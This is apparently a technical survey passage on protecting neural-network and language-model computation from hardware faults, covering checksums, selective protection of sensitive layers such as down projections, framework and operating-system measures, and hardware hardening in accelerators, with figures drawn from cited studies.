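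Suppose a query gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75 to the value vectors (2, 4) and (6, 8). The output is (5, 7), whose entries add up to 12. The extra numbers are the sums of the two value vectors, 6 and 14, and 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 14 is also 12.

In simulations of two designs, the check increased chip area by 4.55% and power by 1.53% on average, excluding memory. Titopoulos and colleagues report that, with one flipped bit per run, the check detected 96.9% to 98.9% of errors. In another 0.6% to 2.7% of runs, the error occurred in the checking circuit and caused a false alarm. They did not measure how the errors affected a model's answers.

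The check verifies that the hardware mixed the value vectors correctly with the weights it had, but not that the weights were right, so it doesn't cover the whole of attention, including softmax, as they say it does. If an error changes the weights in the example to 0.5 and 0.5, the output becomes (4, 6) and the extra number becomes 10, so the check still passes. This is hard to reconcile with the reported detection rate, because the simulated errors also struck the stored query vectors, which determine the weights. A design that needs correct weights should check the scores separately, as FT-Transformer does. ATTNChecker, a checksum method for training, also verifies the matrix products one by one but targets only infinities, NaNs and extremely large values.

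### Repeating work only when errors matter

Integer arithmetic has no rounding, so any difference between the two sides of an integer checksum is a real error. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied whether such errors are worth correcting in accelerators that multiply 8-bit integers and add the products in 32 bits. They wanted to run the chip at a lower voltage, which saves energy but slows some signals enough to cause errors. An ordinary checksum would then trigger so many repeated calculations that most of the energy saving would be lost.

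Their check works as follows:

1. The circuit compares the predicted and actual sums for each column of the result.
2. It adds up the differences to obtain the total deviation D.
3. It calculates a size limit L from log₂ L = b − (a − 1) × log₂ D, where a is greater than 1. The larger the total deviation, the smaller the errors that count.
4. It counts the differences that exceed L.
5. If the count is above a limit for that component, the chip repeats the multiplication at normal voltage. Otherwise it accepts the result.

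The researchers found a, b and the limit on the count by injecting errors into each component, allowing perplexity to rise by up to 0.3 or accuracy to fall by up to 0.5%. Most components tolerate a few large errors or many small ones, but not a moderate number of medium-sized ones. The output and down projections tolerate only small errors, so even a few large ones require repeating the multiplication.

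The design adds a row or column of arithmetic units to a 256 × 256 array, plus a small circuit that calculates and counts the deviations. These additions increase area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%. When the voltage was lowered from the normal 0.9 volts to 0.72, errors in the key projection of OPT-1.3B raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The design used 23% less energy than earlier methods.

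The key projection is one of the tolerant components. For the output and down projections and their counterpart in OPT, the energy saving was only 2.4% to 3.4%, and the best voltage was 0.82 or 0.83 V. Xie and colleagues' statistical method therefore offers sensitive layers little advantage over an ordinary checksum. It also offers little to any layer on a chip at normal voltage, where errors are so rare that repeating the multiplication after each one adds almost no work. The method doesn't cover text generation for a single user, because accelerators usually run the multiplications for that on separate vector units.

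### Checking only the sensitive layers

Huang and colleagues applied checksums only to layers that keep or narrow the width of the vector, which in Phi-3.5-mini are the output and down projections. In tests of three language models on four tasks, this protection recovered from 80.04% of the accuracy lost to errors (Gemma on programming problems) to 90.31% (Phi on maths problems).

The protected layers accounted for 30.56% to 32.14% of the matrix work. In Phi, the output projection does about 9.4 million multiplications per token and the down projection about 25.2 million, out of 113.2 million across a block's projections. DeepSeek 7B has separate query, key and value projections that also keep the width, but its figure of 30.57% matches the output and down projections alone. The experiment is therefore better evidence for protecting those two layers than for the general rule about width.

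The 31% is the share of arithmetic that is protected, and Huang and colleagues did not measure the added running time. They note that checksums require extra memory accesses, which is a disadvantage because memory access already takes up much of a language model's running time. If the overhead is proportional to the protected work, the 6% to 13% that Altenbernd and colleagues measured for all linear layers would shrink to about 2% to 4%. Kosaian and Rashmi's results show that it need not be proportional, since a check can add much more time to one layer than to another with the same amount of arithmetic.

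## What can the framework and the operating system do for one layer?

The framework, a library such as PyTorch that runs the network's operations and keeps track of its layers, is the natural place to implement duplication, range restriction and checksums. The operating system manages memory and running programs but has no information about layers. It can still help protect a layer's stored weights if the program puts them in a separate area of memory and requests special treatment for that area.

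### Four places for a check

The simplest place to add protection in PyTorch is a hook that runs after a layer and receives its input and output. Huang and colleagues used hooks to inject errors, but a hook can also clip a down projection's output or verify its checksum. Because it receives only finished results, it can't check a sum before its final rounding or the attention scores inside a combined program such as FlashAttention. It also has to read the output from memory again. The hook-based injector increased running time by 10% to 15%, although part of that came from an extra pass through the model that protection would not need.

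Hooks can fail unnoticed when PyTorch compiles a model, that is, translates it into faster programs that combine several operations. Constable (2023), in *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*, explains that compiled models originally ignored hooks. They now include hooks that engineers install before compilation. By default, changing the hooks afterwards has no effect, so a protection added later may never run. A setting makes PyTorch check for such changes, but this adds some running time. A hook on some common layers, including convolutions, also splits the compiled program at that layer, which can slow the model considerably.

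Another option is to rewrite the computation graph, which is the framework's list of operations and the data that flows between them. Ranger inserts its bounds this way. A check in the graph can be placed after operations that are not separate layers, such as softmax or the addition in a residual connection. The compiler can also merge the check with a neighbouring operation, which avoids the extra memory access.

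Engineers can also build the check into the kernel, the GPU program that computes the layer. There it can use partial sums before they are rounded, which allows the finer tolerances that Gao and colleagues describe. Huang and colleagues call the programming work substantial if it has to cover every kernel in many different models, but protecting only one or two sensitive projections greatly reduces it.

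In instruction duplication, the compiler repeats individual processor instructions with a second set of registers and compares the results before the program stores a value or chooses a branch. The technique also covers memory addresses and loop counters.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | a layer's input and output | steps inside the layer | extra memory access; may split a compiled model |
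| Rewritten graph | the result of any operation | steps inside an operation | extra memory access, unless the compiler merges the check |
| Kernel | partial sums inside the layer | errors in other kernels | programming work |
| Duplicated instructions | nearly every step, including addresses | faults that affect both copies alike | often more than double the running time |

### When the compiler removes the duplicate

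An optimising compiler searches for calculations that occur twice with the same inputs. It performs them once and uses the result in both places, which programmers call common subexpression elimination. This defeats duplication. Suppose a program contains these steps:

1. first = X × W
2. second = X × W
3. raise an alarm if first ≠ second

After the optimisation, "second" is the same value as "first", so the two match even when the product is wrong. The only exception is NaN, which never equals itself.

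The framework JAX offers an optimisation barrier, an operation that returns its input unchanged but stops the compiler from merging calculations across it. The JAX documentation gives the example of two identical sine calculations that stay separate because one goes through a barrier. For a duplicated layer, the safest place for the barrier is before the second multiplication, as in second = barrier(X) × barrier(W), because the compiler then can't treat both multiplications as having the same inputs.

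The barrier also stops the compiler from combining the operations on either side into one kernel, so more data may pass through memory. JAX defines no derivative for it, which makes it awkward to use in training. Engineers can avoid barriers by compiling the second copy as a separate program, or by duplicating instructions after the compiler has finished optimising.

The compiler can also remove range checks. Some settings let it assume that NaNs never occur, so it may delete a test for them. The best precaution is to inject an error into the compiled model and see whether the protection responds. This would also reveal a hook that does not run.

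### A complete protection for small devices

*Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications* (Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues, 2023) protects whole 8-bit integer networks on microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in devices such as drones. It adds checksums to the code of each layer instead of using range restriction. Range restriction is ineffective in these networks because normal activations already use the whole range from −128 to 127, so no wrong value can fall outside it.

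Fully connected layers in these networks multiply a single list of inputs by a weight matrix, as a language model does when it generates one token at a time. Sharif and colleagues therefore kept only the checksum that uses precomputed weight sums.

A plain sum of the outputs would miss some errors. The code loads an input once and uses it for several outputs, so an error in the loaded copy changes all of them, and the changes can cancel. Suppose an input has a weight of 2 for one output and −2 for another. If the input is too high by 1, the first output rises by 2, the second falls by 2, and their sum stays the same. If the code multiplies the second output by 2 before adding, the error changes the total by 2 − 4 = −2 and can be detected. The researchers choose such factors in advance for each group of outputs, so that no input's weights add up to zero after being multiplied by them.

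Checksums on the main multiplication don't protect the epilogue, the code that then adds a constant to each output, converts the sum back to 8 bits, applies the activation function and stores the result. As with softmax, a checksum can't be carried through the nonlinear steps. In convolutional layers, checksums reduced silent data corruption (any undetected change in the network's output) from 10–27% of runs to 1–2%. Errors in the epilogue caused all the remaining cases.

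Sharif and colleagues protected the epilogue in four ways:

1. The code copies each sum and runs the epilogue on both copies.
2. It stores the first result, reads it back through a second copy of the memory address, and compares it with the second result. This catches a value that went to the wrong place. A running total of the storage positions catches an error in the position itself, which would affect both addresses.
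3. It keeps second copies of the constants that the whole layer uses and compares them at the end.
4. It sets a flag to 0 at the start of the layer and to 1 at the end, and checks the flag before leaving. This catches a jump that skips part of the calculation.

The researchers simulated a processor and flipped one bit in a random register at a random moment, 200,000 times for each version of each network. The protected versions run longer, which gives particles more time to strike, so the researchers scaled up those versions' error rates accordingly. They measured running time as the number of instructions. The older protection in the table combines existing checksums with instruction duplication and leaves about as many errors undetected as the new one.

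| Network | Undetected wrong outputs, no protection | Undetected wrong outputs, new protection | Extra running time, older protection | Extra running time, new protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 35.54% | 0.19% | 135.8% | 10.5% |
| Speech recognition | 17.49% | 0.03% | 45.1% | 23.5% |
| Video recognition | 13.71% | 0.18% | 48.9% | 24.6% |
| Image classification | 27.81% | 0.07% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

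The saving is greatest for the anomaly-detection network because it consists mainly of fully connected layers. The new protection increased memory use by less than 5%. Most of the remaining errors occurred in framework code outside the layers.

A faster version omits the checks on individual outputs and is designed only to prevent wrong labels. It added 6% to 13% to the running time of the three networks that assign labels. Undetected changes in the output rose to between 1.0% and 1.5% of runs, but the label was wrong in less than 0.005%, compared with 2.4% to 7.9% without protection.

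Protecting only some layers isn't worthwhile when the others are about as sensitive, as in the speech network. There, depthwise convolutions, which process each feature map separately, caused 19% of the silent data corruption and, judging by the measured overheads, took about 20% of the running time. Protecting only the other convolutions would add roughly 11% to the running time and leave wrong outputs in about 3.4% of runs. Applying the lower-overhead version of the checks to every layer also adds 11% but leaves wrong outputs in only 1.2% of runs.

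All these figures come from simulated transient errors in registers. They say nothing about wrong weights in memory or permanent faults.

### Telling the operating system which weights matter

The operating system divides memory into pages, usually of 4 KB, and runs each program as a process with its own pages. In a 16-bit format, one down projection of Llama 2 7B takes up about 90 MB, or 22,016 pages, which the operating system treats like any others. To protect these weights, the program has to load them into an area that begins and ends at page boundaries, and then request more reliable memory for that area. The GPU's driver manages weights in GPU memory, so protections for main memory don't automatically apply to them.

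Mirrored memory is one kind of more reliable memory. The memory controller writes the same data to two places and uses the second copy if error-correcting code can't repair the first. Mirroring doubles the memory the data takes up, so mirroring only the sensitive layers saves memory. The down projections in all 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B take up 2.9 GB, and mirroring them would increase the memory for the model's weights by about 21%. Linux has an option that keeps the operating system's own data in mirrored memory, but it doesn't place a program's weights there. On a machine where only some of the memory has error-correcting code, the sensitive weights belong in that part.

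A program can also check its own pages. The weights of a finished model never change, so the program can store a checksum of each page when it loads the model, recalculate the checksums regularly, and reload any page that no longer matches. At a memory speed of 20 GB per second, reading a 90 MB layer takes 4.5 milliseconds, so one check per second would use less than 0.5% of the memory bandwidth. A flipped bit would remain in use for half a second on average, and any answers the model produced in that time could be wrong.

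### EDEN and memory of different quality

*EDEN* (Koppula, Orosa and colleagues, 2019) takes the opposite approach to placement and moves data that can tolerate errors to less reliable memory. Lowering the voltage of DRAM, the usual type of main memory, saves energy, and shortening its internal waiting times makes it faster. Both changes cause more flipped bits.

Their method first retrains the network with flipped bits, raising the error rate gradually because a high rate from the start can ruin the training. It then measures how many flipped bits each layer's weights and inputs tolerate. Finally, it assigns each layer's weights and inputs to the memory regions with the lowest voltage or shortest waiting time whose errors stay within those limits.

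The memory controller also replaces implausibly large values with zero. In networks that use 32-bit floating-point numbers, this raised the tolerable error rate from one bit in ten million to one in a thousand. Clipping the values to the nearest bound gave lower accuracy than replacing them with zero, as Geissler and colleagues also found for errors in weights.

Networks met the target of staying within 1% of their original accuracy with 0.5% to 5% of their bits flipped, depending on the network. In simulations, lower voltage reduced memory energy use by an average of 21% on a CPU, 37% on a GPU and 31% to 32% on two AI accelerators. Shorter waiting times made networks 8% faster on the CPU and 2.7% faster on the GPU, but had no effect on the accelerators because they already fetch data in advance. When no accuracy loss was allowed, memory energy use on the CPU fell by 16% and networks ran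 4% faster.

Memory accounts for only part of a system's energy use. Koppula and colleagues estimated a total energy saving of just 7% for convolutional layers on one of the accelerators.

These savings came from a single setting for the whole memory module, which had to suit the least tolerant data. The researchers measured tolerance layer by layer only in ResNet101, an image classifier. Some of its data tolerated up to 13% flipped bits, compared with 4% when the rate was the same everywhere, and the first layers tolerated less than the middle ones. The researchers also worked out how to spread the network over four memory regions with different voltages, but they gave no energy saving for that arrangement, which would require a modified memory controller and modified DRAM. EDEN is therefore good evidence that layers differ in how reliable their memory needs to be, but it doesn't show how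 much energy a separate setting for each layer would save.

The retraining also has to simulate errors in the same pattern as the real chip's. It brought little improvement when the patterns differed.

### Sensitive and tolerant data in the same row

Akiyama (2021), in *The Granularity Gap Problem*, describes a limit of this kind of placement. DRAM applies the same timing to a whole row, typically 2 KB, but many programs store critical and tolerant data side by side. For example, a record might contain a memory address, which must be exact, and a score, which need not be. Of 22 standard test programs, 14 potentially had this problem. Separating the data into different rows made one program up to 8.13% slower, which would cancel most of the 8% to 10% speedup that Akiyama assumes for less reliable memory.

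Akiyama notes that the problem does not affect a neural network's weight matrices, because they are large enough to fill whole rows. A down projection of Llama 2 7B would fill about 44,000 rows.

The problem returns if only certain weights within a layer are sensitive. A 2 KB row holds 1,024 weights in a 16-bit format. If the most sensitive 1% of weights are scattered at random, more than 99.99% of rows contain at least one of them, so almost the whole layer needs reliable memory. Akiyama describes a partial solution by Nguyen and colleagues, who rearrange the data to store important bits, such as the signs of many numbers, together in more reliable rows. This works for neural networks because they read whole matrices anyway.

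### Moving data away from failing memory

When an error-correcting code repairs a flipped bit, the memory controller can report the affected page to the operating system. Repeated reports may mean the memory is failing. Linux can then copy the data to another page and permanently stop using the old one, a process called page retirement. The program keeps running because it uses virtual addresses, which the operating system redirects to the new page.

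GPU drivers can retire pages too. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the A100 instead replace a faulty memory row with a spare one, and the replacement takes effect after the GPU resets.

*Copy-on-Flip* (Di Dio, Koning and colleagues, 2023) turned page retirement into a defence against Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in one memory row by rapidly accessing its neighbours. To get past error-correcting code, the attacker has to flip at least three bits in the same word at once. The attacker has to find suitable bits by testing them one at a time, and each successful test causes a corrected error that the memory controller reports.

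After the first corrected error on a page, Copy-on-Flip marks the page. After the second, it pauses all user programs, moves the data, retires the page and lets the programs continue. The attacker therefore never finds the third bit. The cost depended on the type of program:

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Programs that mostly calculate or use memory (SPEC CPU2017) | 0.2% more running time |
| Web browser | 1.1% more running time |
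| Web server at full load | 10.56% fewer requests per second |

Most of the overhead comes from making the operating system's own memory movable, since Linux could already move the memory of ordinary programs. A model running on a CPU spends most of its time calculating, so its overhead should be close to the lowest figure, but Di Dio and colleagues did not test a neural network.

Copy-on-Flip moved the affected page every time in tests that used a hardware testing feature to inject errors. The tests relied on injected errors because published attack programs flipped no bits on the test machine. Using data on 40 memory modules, the paper estimates that an attack would make the system retire 1.26% of its pages on a typical module and 9.3% on the worst.

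Copy-on-Flip doesn't cover buffers that devices access directly, which can include the main memory that a GPU copies weights from. It also treats all pages alike. If the program identified the pages of a sensitive layer, the operating system could move them after the first corrected error instead of the second. That would probably add little overhead, because corrected errors are rare in normal operation and one layer occupies only a small part of memory.

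### Restarting a process or repeating it elsewhere

Restarting a process reloads the weights, which removes a wrong value from memory. If a check has identified the affected layer, reloading that layer is enough. Neither step repairs a defective arithmetic unit, so if the alarms continue, the process has to move to another device.

Running the whole process on two devices and comparing the answers covers almost everything, including permanent faults and errors in the framework's code. But it doubles the computation, and the operating system can't repeat just one layer, so the program would have to run that layer as a separate process on the second device. For a down projection of Llama 2 7B, the program would send about 22 KB per token and receive 8 KB back, and the second device would need its own copy of the 90 MB of weights. This is little data per token, but protecting the layer in every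 block would take 32 exchanges per token, and the model would have to wait for each exchange or risk continuing with a wrong result.

Repeating only a random 1% of requests on another device takes less computation, adding about 1%, but it can expose a defective chip only slowly. If the chip gives one wrong answer in 1,000 requests, it would handle about 100,000 requests on average, and give about 100 wrong answers, before the comparison found one. As with other exact comparisons, both devices must round identically and use the same random numbers.

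## What can be built into the hardware?

Chip designers can strengthen the storage cells that hold important bits, triplicate small but critical circuits, add checks beside the multipliers, or make one half of a chip repeat the work of the other half. These protections also cover faults that software checks tend to miss, such as a skipped step inside a multiplication. However, all layers of a network usually run on the same circuits, so a hardened circuit protects every layer and uses area and power even when a layer doesn't need it. Protecting only a sensitive layer requires hardware that can switch its protection on and off. One such design makes the chip's neural-network accelerator 15% larger and nearly doubles the running time of the protected layers only.

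### Errors inside a systolic array

Many AI chips multiply matrices with a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) studies an array in which each unit holds one weight. Inputs move left to right through the grid, and sums move top to bottom.

Suppose a 2 × 2 array holds the weights [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and receives the input row (1, 2). The 1 passes through the top row and the 2 through the bottom row. In the left column, the top unit computes 1 × 5 = 5, and the bottom unit adds 2 × 7 to get 19. The right column computes 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The array processes a larger matrix in pieces, and an accumulator below each column adds up the partial sums.

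In an output-stationary array, each unit instead keeps the running sum for one output, while the inputs and weights both move through the grid. *Thales* (2022) gives the shares of storage cells in a 32 × 32 array of this type:

| Where the bit is stored | Share of storage cells | Effect of a flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| Input registers | 31% | the remaining units in the row use a wrong input |
| Weight registers | 31% | the remaining units on the weight's path use a wrong weight |
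| Output registers | 22% | one output is wrong |
| Control | 17% | units skip steps or put sums in the wrong place |

An error in a multiplier produces a wrong product, which goes into the running sum.

Jonckers and colleagues simulated flipped bits in an array with 8-bit inputs and weights and 32-bit sums. The accumulators, which store the sums, were the most sensitive part because they hold their values for a long time and a flip in a high bit of a 32-bit number can change it enormously. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a flipped accumulator bit changed the label up to about 25% of the time. In LeNet, a small image classifier, it changed the label at most 2.5% of the time for digits but up to 30% for the harder CIFAR-10 images. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed a label.

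Injecting errors in software can overstate how often hardware faults change a network's output. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) injected nearly 42 million errors into ten image networks, either in the software's variables or in a detailed simulation of an 8 × 8 hardware array. On average, errors injected in software changed the network's label 2.98% of the time, compared with 0.55% for errors injected in the simulated hardware. In DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, the figures were 9.95% and 0.91%. The rates differ partly because many hardware errors disappear inside the array, for example when a wrong weight is multiplied by an input of zero.

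### Why control faults can escape

Each unit in the array that Tonetto and colleagues simulated receives two control signals. The "valid" signal indicates that new numbers have arrived. If a fault switches it off for one cycle, the unit leaves one product out of its sum. The "propagate" signal makes a unit replace its sum with the sum from the unit above, which the array needs to load starting values and output results. If a fault switches this signal on during a calculation, the unit replaces its sum and passes the signal down, so every unit below it does the same, and faults near the top of a column do the most harm.

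Range restriction misses most of these errors, because a sum with one product missing, or a neighbour's sum, is usually still within the allowed range. A checksum can detect them, but a correction method designed to fix one wrong entry can't repair a whole column of them.

A fault in the controller that directs the whole array is harder to detect, because it can affect the calculation and the check in the same way. For example, the correct product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. If the controller ends the calculation one step early, every output lacks its second product, and the result is [[5, 6], [15, 18]]. If the array also computes the checksums by processing the column sums of A, 4 and 6, as an extra input row, that row lacks its second product too and gives 4 × 5 = 20 and 4 × 6 = 24. The columns of the result also add up to 20 and 24, so the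 check passes even though every output is wrong. Duplication fails in the same way if one controller directs both copies.

In *Safe-NEureka*, Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues (2026) injected 100,000 single-bit errors into an accelerator's unprotected controller in simulation. Most errors that had a visible effect produced wrong results rather than a hang, typically because a corrupted counter reached its end too soon. Li and colleagues left control faults out of their 2017 study because the main processor does most of the scheduling, but that assumption is too optimistic for accelerators that run their own loops.

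### Hardening the bits that matter

A latch is a circuit that stores one bit between steps of a calculation. Li and colleagues considered three kinds of hardened latch:

| Latch | Area | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | – |
| Suppresses the effect of a particle strike | 1.15 | 6.3-fold |
| Stores the bit redundantly | 2 | 37-fold |
| Triplicated | 3.5 | 1,000,000-fold |

Triplicating every latch would add 250% to the latch area. But in the networks tested, only flips in high-order bits were likely to change the predicted label. These bits are the upper exponent bits in floating-point numbers and the integer bits in fixed-point numbers. Selective latch hardening uses the strongest latches for these bits and smaller ones for the rest. For AlexNet, the best mixture reduced the rate of harmful latch errors 100-fold and added about 20% to the latch area in float16 and 25%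 in a 16-bit fixed-point format.

How much latch hardening helps a whole chip depends on the chip's other memories. For AlexNet in the fixed-point format, Li and colleagues estimated 0.002 failures per billion hours from the latches in the arithmetic units, but 3.0 from the small memories that hold the filters. Hardening the latches would therefore make almost no difference to the chip's failure rate until error-correcting code or another method protects the filter memories.

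It also doesn't cover errors that begin in the logic between latches. Li and colleagues ignored these because logic is much less sensitive to particle strikes. *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers* (2026) compared ways of triplicating the routers that carry data across an AI chip. Triplicating only the stored bits left errors from the logic uncorrected, and triplicating the router as one large block let faults accumulate over time. Only full triplication withstood both problems. It added the most overhead to the router itself, but only moderately increased the area and power of the complete computing block around it.

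### Triplicating parts of a unit

Designers can also triplicate only some of the logic in each multiply-and-add unit. Liu and colleagues' design triplicates only the adder cells that produce the high output bits. For the same level of protection, it needs much less area than triplicating the whole unit.

*Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with two arrays. The main array computes most neurons and protects only their most important bits, while a small, better-protected array recomputes the sensitive neurons. The design also restricts which bits of the wide sum the chip may keep as its shorter output, which limits how much logic needs protection.

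The shares from *Thales* allow a rough estimate of the added area. If a triplicated storage cell is 3.5 times as large as an ordinary one, triplicating all the output registers would add about 55% to the total area of the storage cells. Triplicating only the top quarter of their bits would add about 14%, and triplicating the control cells would add about 43%. Protecting the multipliers, if they also needed it, would add further area.

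*Timing Fragility Aware Selective Hardening of RISCV Soft Processors* (2026) tested a small general-purpose processor on a reprogrammable chip. Triplicating the whole processor added about 180% to its area. Triplicating only selected parts added 58% and achieved nearly 90% of the improvement in reliability. Duplicating those parts added 23%, but duplication can only detect errors, not correct them. Tedeschi and colleagues cite Aphelios, an AI accelerator that duplicates its control circuits and recomputes the most significant outputs on a smaller second array. It needs 30.6% more area and 33% more energy.

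### A different check for each circuit

An accelerator can also use a different protection method for each of its parts. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this for block floating point, a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent, so an error in that exponent rescales the whole group. The array multiplies the fractions as integers, while a few separate adders compute the exponents.

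They protect three parts:

- **The array** has an integer checksum circuit, as in ReaLM.
- **The exponent adders** finish long before the array, so they use the spare time to repeat their work. The second time, each adder receives a different pair of numbers, which makes it less likely that a permanent fault will produce the same error twice.
- **The format converters** take up only 0.2% of the accelerator, so the designers simply duplicate them.

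The checks detected more than 98% of injected errors and increased running time by 3.55% on average. Full duplication within the same chip area increased running time by 20% to 132%. The checks added 9.4% to 17% to the area of a 16 × 16 array, but 1.3% to 1.8% to the area of a 128 × 128 array, because the checking circuits grow more slowly than the array.

The injected errors were in memory and data-path registers, so the 98% doesn't include faults in the controller. The design detects errors but doesn't correct them, so the system then has to repeat the calculation or switch to a safe state.

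### Switching on redundancy for one layer

Safe-NEureka is an accelerator for satellites, which need reliable results for tasks such as avoiding collisions but can accept occasional errors when they sort images. It has 16 processing units in two halves of eight. In performance mode, the halves work on different parts of a layer. In redundant mode, both halves work on the same part:

1. The chip sends the same inputs to both halves, but the second half starts one clock cycle later. A brief disturbance that affects both halves at once then strikes them at different steps and is unlikely to cause the same error in both.
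2. The chip delays the first half's outputs by one cycle and compares all the output bits before it writes anything to memory.
3. If the outputs differ, the chip returns to the start of that part of the layer and computes it again. A second address counter keeps the starting position until the outputs match.

The controller directs both halves, so the designers triplicated it. This added 240% to the controller's area, but the controller makes up only about 10% of the accelerator. Both halves also receive the same weights, so an error-correcting code protects the connection to memory.

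All the protections together increased the accelerator's area from 0.235 to 0.271 square millimetres, or 15%. The table shows the cost for one layer with 3 × 3 filters and 256 input channels:

| | Unprotected accelerator | Performance mode | Redundant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 20.36 µs | 21.4 µs | 38.94 µs |
| Power | 218.5 mW | 234.7 mW | 241.7 mW |
| Energy | 4.45 µJ | 5.0 µJ | 9.4 µJ |

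Redundant mode takes slightly less than twice as long as performance mode because it doubles the time for multiplication but not for loading inputs.

Tedeschi and colleagues injected one transient error per run, with 100,000 runs for each of two layer types, and counted a run as wrong if any incorrect result reached memory. Between 6.5% and 7.6% of runs were wrong in the unprotected accelerator, compared with 0.20% to 0.25% in redundant mode. The chip corrected every error it detected. Most of the remaining failures came from the circuits that vote on the controller's output or correct memory errors.

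A processor can change the mode whenever the accelerator is idle between jobs, so a program could use redundant mode for a single layer. If that layer accounts for a share f of the running time in performance mode, the new running time is

T = T₀ × (1 + 0.82f),

where T₀ is the time with every layer in performance mode and 0.82 comes from 38.94 ÷ 21.4 − 1. For a network of ten layers like the one in the table, this gives:

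| Mode | Time for ten layers |
|---|---|
| Unprotected accelerator | 203.6 µs |
| All layers in performance mode | 214.0 µs |
| One layer in redundant mode | 231.5 µs |
| All layers in redundant mode | 389.4 µs |

Protecting one layer therefore adds 8.2% to the running time in performance mode, or 13.7% compared with the unprotected accelerator. If that layer caused half of all wrong results, redundant mode would prevent about 48% of all wrong results. This calculation excludes the brief pause for changing modes, and Tedeschi and colleagues tested whole networks only with every layer in the same mode.

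The hardware recovers quickly because it repeats only one part of a layer, which takes 2,430 clock cycles, or about 4.9 microseconds, for the layer in the table. Restarting a whole job in software takes longer, but this halved the accelerator's speed only at about 2,000 faults per second. At the rates the paper cites for memory in orbit, 128 kilobytes would have a flipped bit about once in five years in low orbit, and about every eight seconds in a higher orbit during an extreme solar storm. At these rates, hardware recovery makes little difference to average speed, so it is useful mainly for meeting deadlines.

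The tests covered only transient faults. A permanent fault in one half would also make the outputs differ, but they would differ again on every retry, so the system would need a limit on retries and another way to finish the work.

### Two complete chips

Tesla's self-driving computer takes the opposite approach and carries two complete chips. Comparing two chips' answers has the same wide coverage as running a process on two devices, although it can miss an error if both chips have the same defect. It also doesn't require engineers to know which layers are sensitive.

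A second chip can also keep working after the first has failed completely. Selective hardening can't provide this, because a broken clock or power supply would stop the hardened circuits too. The second chip needs its own clock and power supply for the same reason. If the two chips produce different results, the system needs a self-test, a third result to compare or a safe way to stop.

Checking each answer with a second chip adds hardware and roughly doubles the energy used. This is easier to justify in a car, where losing the computer could cause a crash, than in a device that can repeat a calculation. Hardening the sensitive circuits in each chip as well would reduce the number of mismatches the system has to resolve.

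### Working around a permanently faulty unit

A chip with one defective multiplier can stay in use if it can locate that unit and move its work to others. *FLARE* (2026) presents a method that locates a faulty unit in a systolic array by running specially chosen test inputs, without redundant hardware. With 16-bit integers, the method almost never failed on arrays up to 256 units wide.

Liu and colleagues describe HyCA, an accelerator with a small group of spare multipliers beside the main array. A self-test at start-up records which units are faulty. The main array runs as usual, and the spare multipliers recompute the faulty units' outputs and overwrite the wrong results. Older designs had one spare for each row or column, so they could fail if two units in the same row were faulty. HyCA can replace faulty units anywhere in the array as long as it has enough spares. Tedeschi and colleagues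 put HyCA's extra area at less than 3%.

A simpler design bypasses the faulty unit, which leaves its products out of the sum. This can lower accuracy, so engineers may have to retrain the network for each defective chip. Neither method helps against soft errors or defects that appear only under conditions the self-test didn't reproduce.

### Lower voltage and late signals

Chips normally run at a somewhat higher voltage than they need, so that even the slowest signal arrives before the circuit stores it. Reducing this margin saves energy, because the energy used to switch a circuit is proportional to the square of the voltage. For example, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts saves 36% of the switching energy. But some signals then arrive late, and the chip stores wrong values.

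A Razor circuit detects late signals by sampling each one twice, the second time slightly later. If the samples differ, the signal was still changing when the chip first stored it. Liu and colleagues describe an accelerator called Minerva that uses Razor to find faulty bits or words in its low-voltage memory and then masks them. Minerva tolerated a fault probability above one in 1,000 and used 2.7 times less power. Another design ran a reprogrammable chip faster than its rated speed, used checksums to catch timing errors, and processed up to 60% more data.

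Some designs set the voltage separately for each layer, so a sensitive layer can keep its full margin. In Llama 2 7B, the down projections do 22% of the arithmetic in the model's projections. Running them at 0.9 volts and the other projections at 0.72 would save about 28% of the switching energy compared with running them all at 0.9. This estimate leaves out the energy and time needed to switch voltages, which could be significant if the chip had to do it twice in every transformer block.

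### Residue checks

A residue check uses remainders to verify arithmetic. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of the numbers multiplied. For example, 12 and 9 leave remainders of 5 and 2 when divided by 7. Their product, 108, should therefore leave the same remainder as 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3, and it does. If a flipped bit changes 108 to 124, the remainder becomes 5, and the check detects the error.

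The same rule works for sums, so a small circuit can carry the remainders through a series of multiplications and additions. Flipping one bit changes an integer by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 7, so checking the remainder after division by 7 catches any single-bit flip in a result. A random wrong value would pass about one time in seven, and checking with a second divisor makes this rarer. Rounding changes the remainder, so the method suits integers better than floating-point numbers.

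*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026) proposes chips that detect errors this way but don't correct them. Correcting an error in hardware could take more resources than the multiplication. The circuit checks the running sum after every four products. If the check fails, it discards those four products and continues from the previous sum. In their example with 12-bit numbers, carrying a 3-bit remainder adds only a few percent to the size of the arithmetic circuits.

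Discarding products replaces an error of any size with a small gap in the sum. A down projection in Llama 2 7B adds 11,008 products for each output, or 2,752 groups of four. If 1% of the groups failed, each output would lose about 28 groups. An ordinary model can still fail badly if a gap removes one of the few very large values it depends on. McCourt and colleagues therefore train the model with random groups missing, so it learns to work without them.

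### Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

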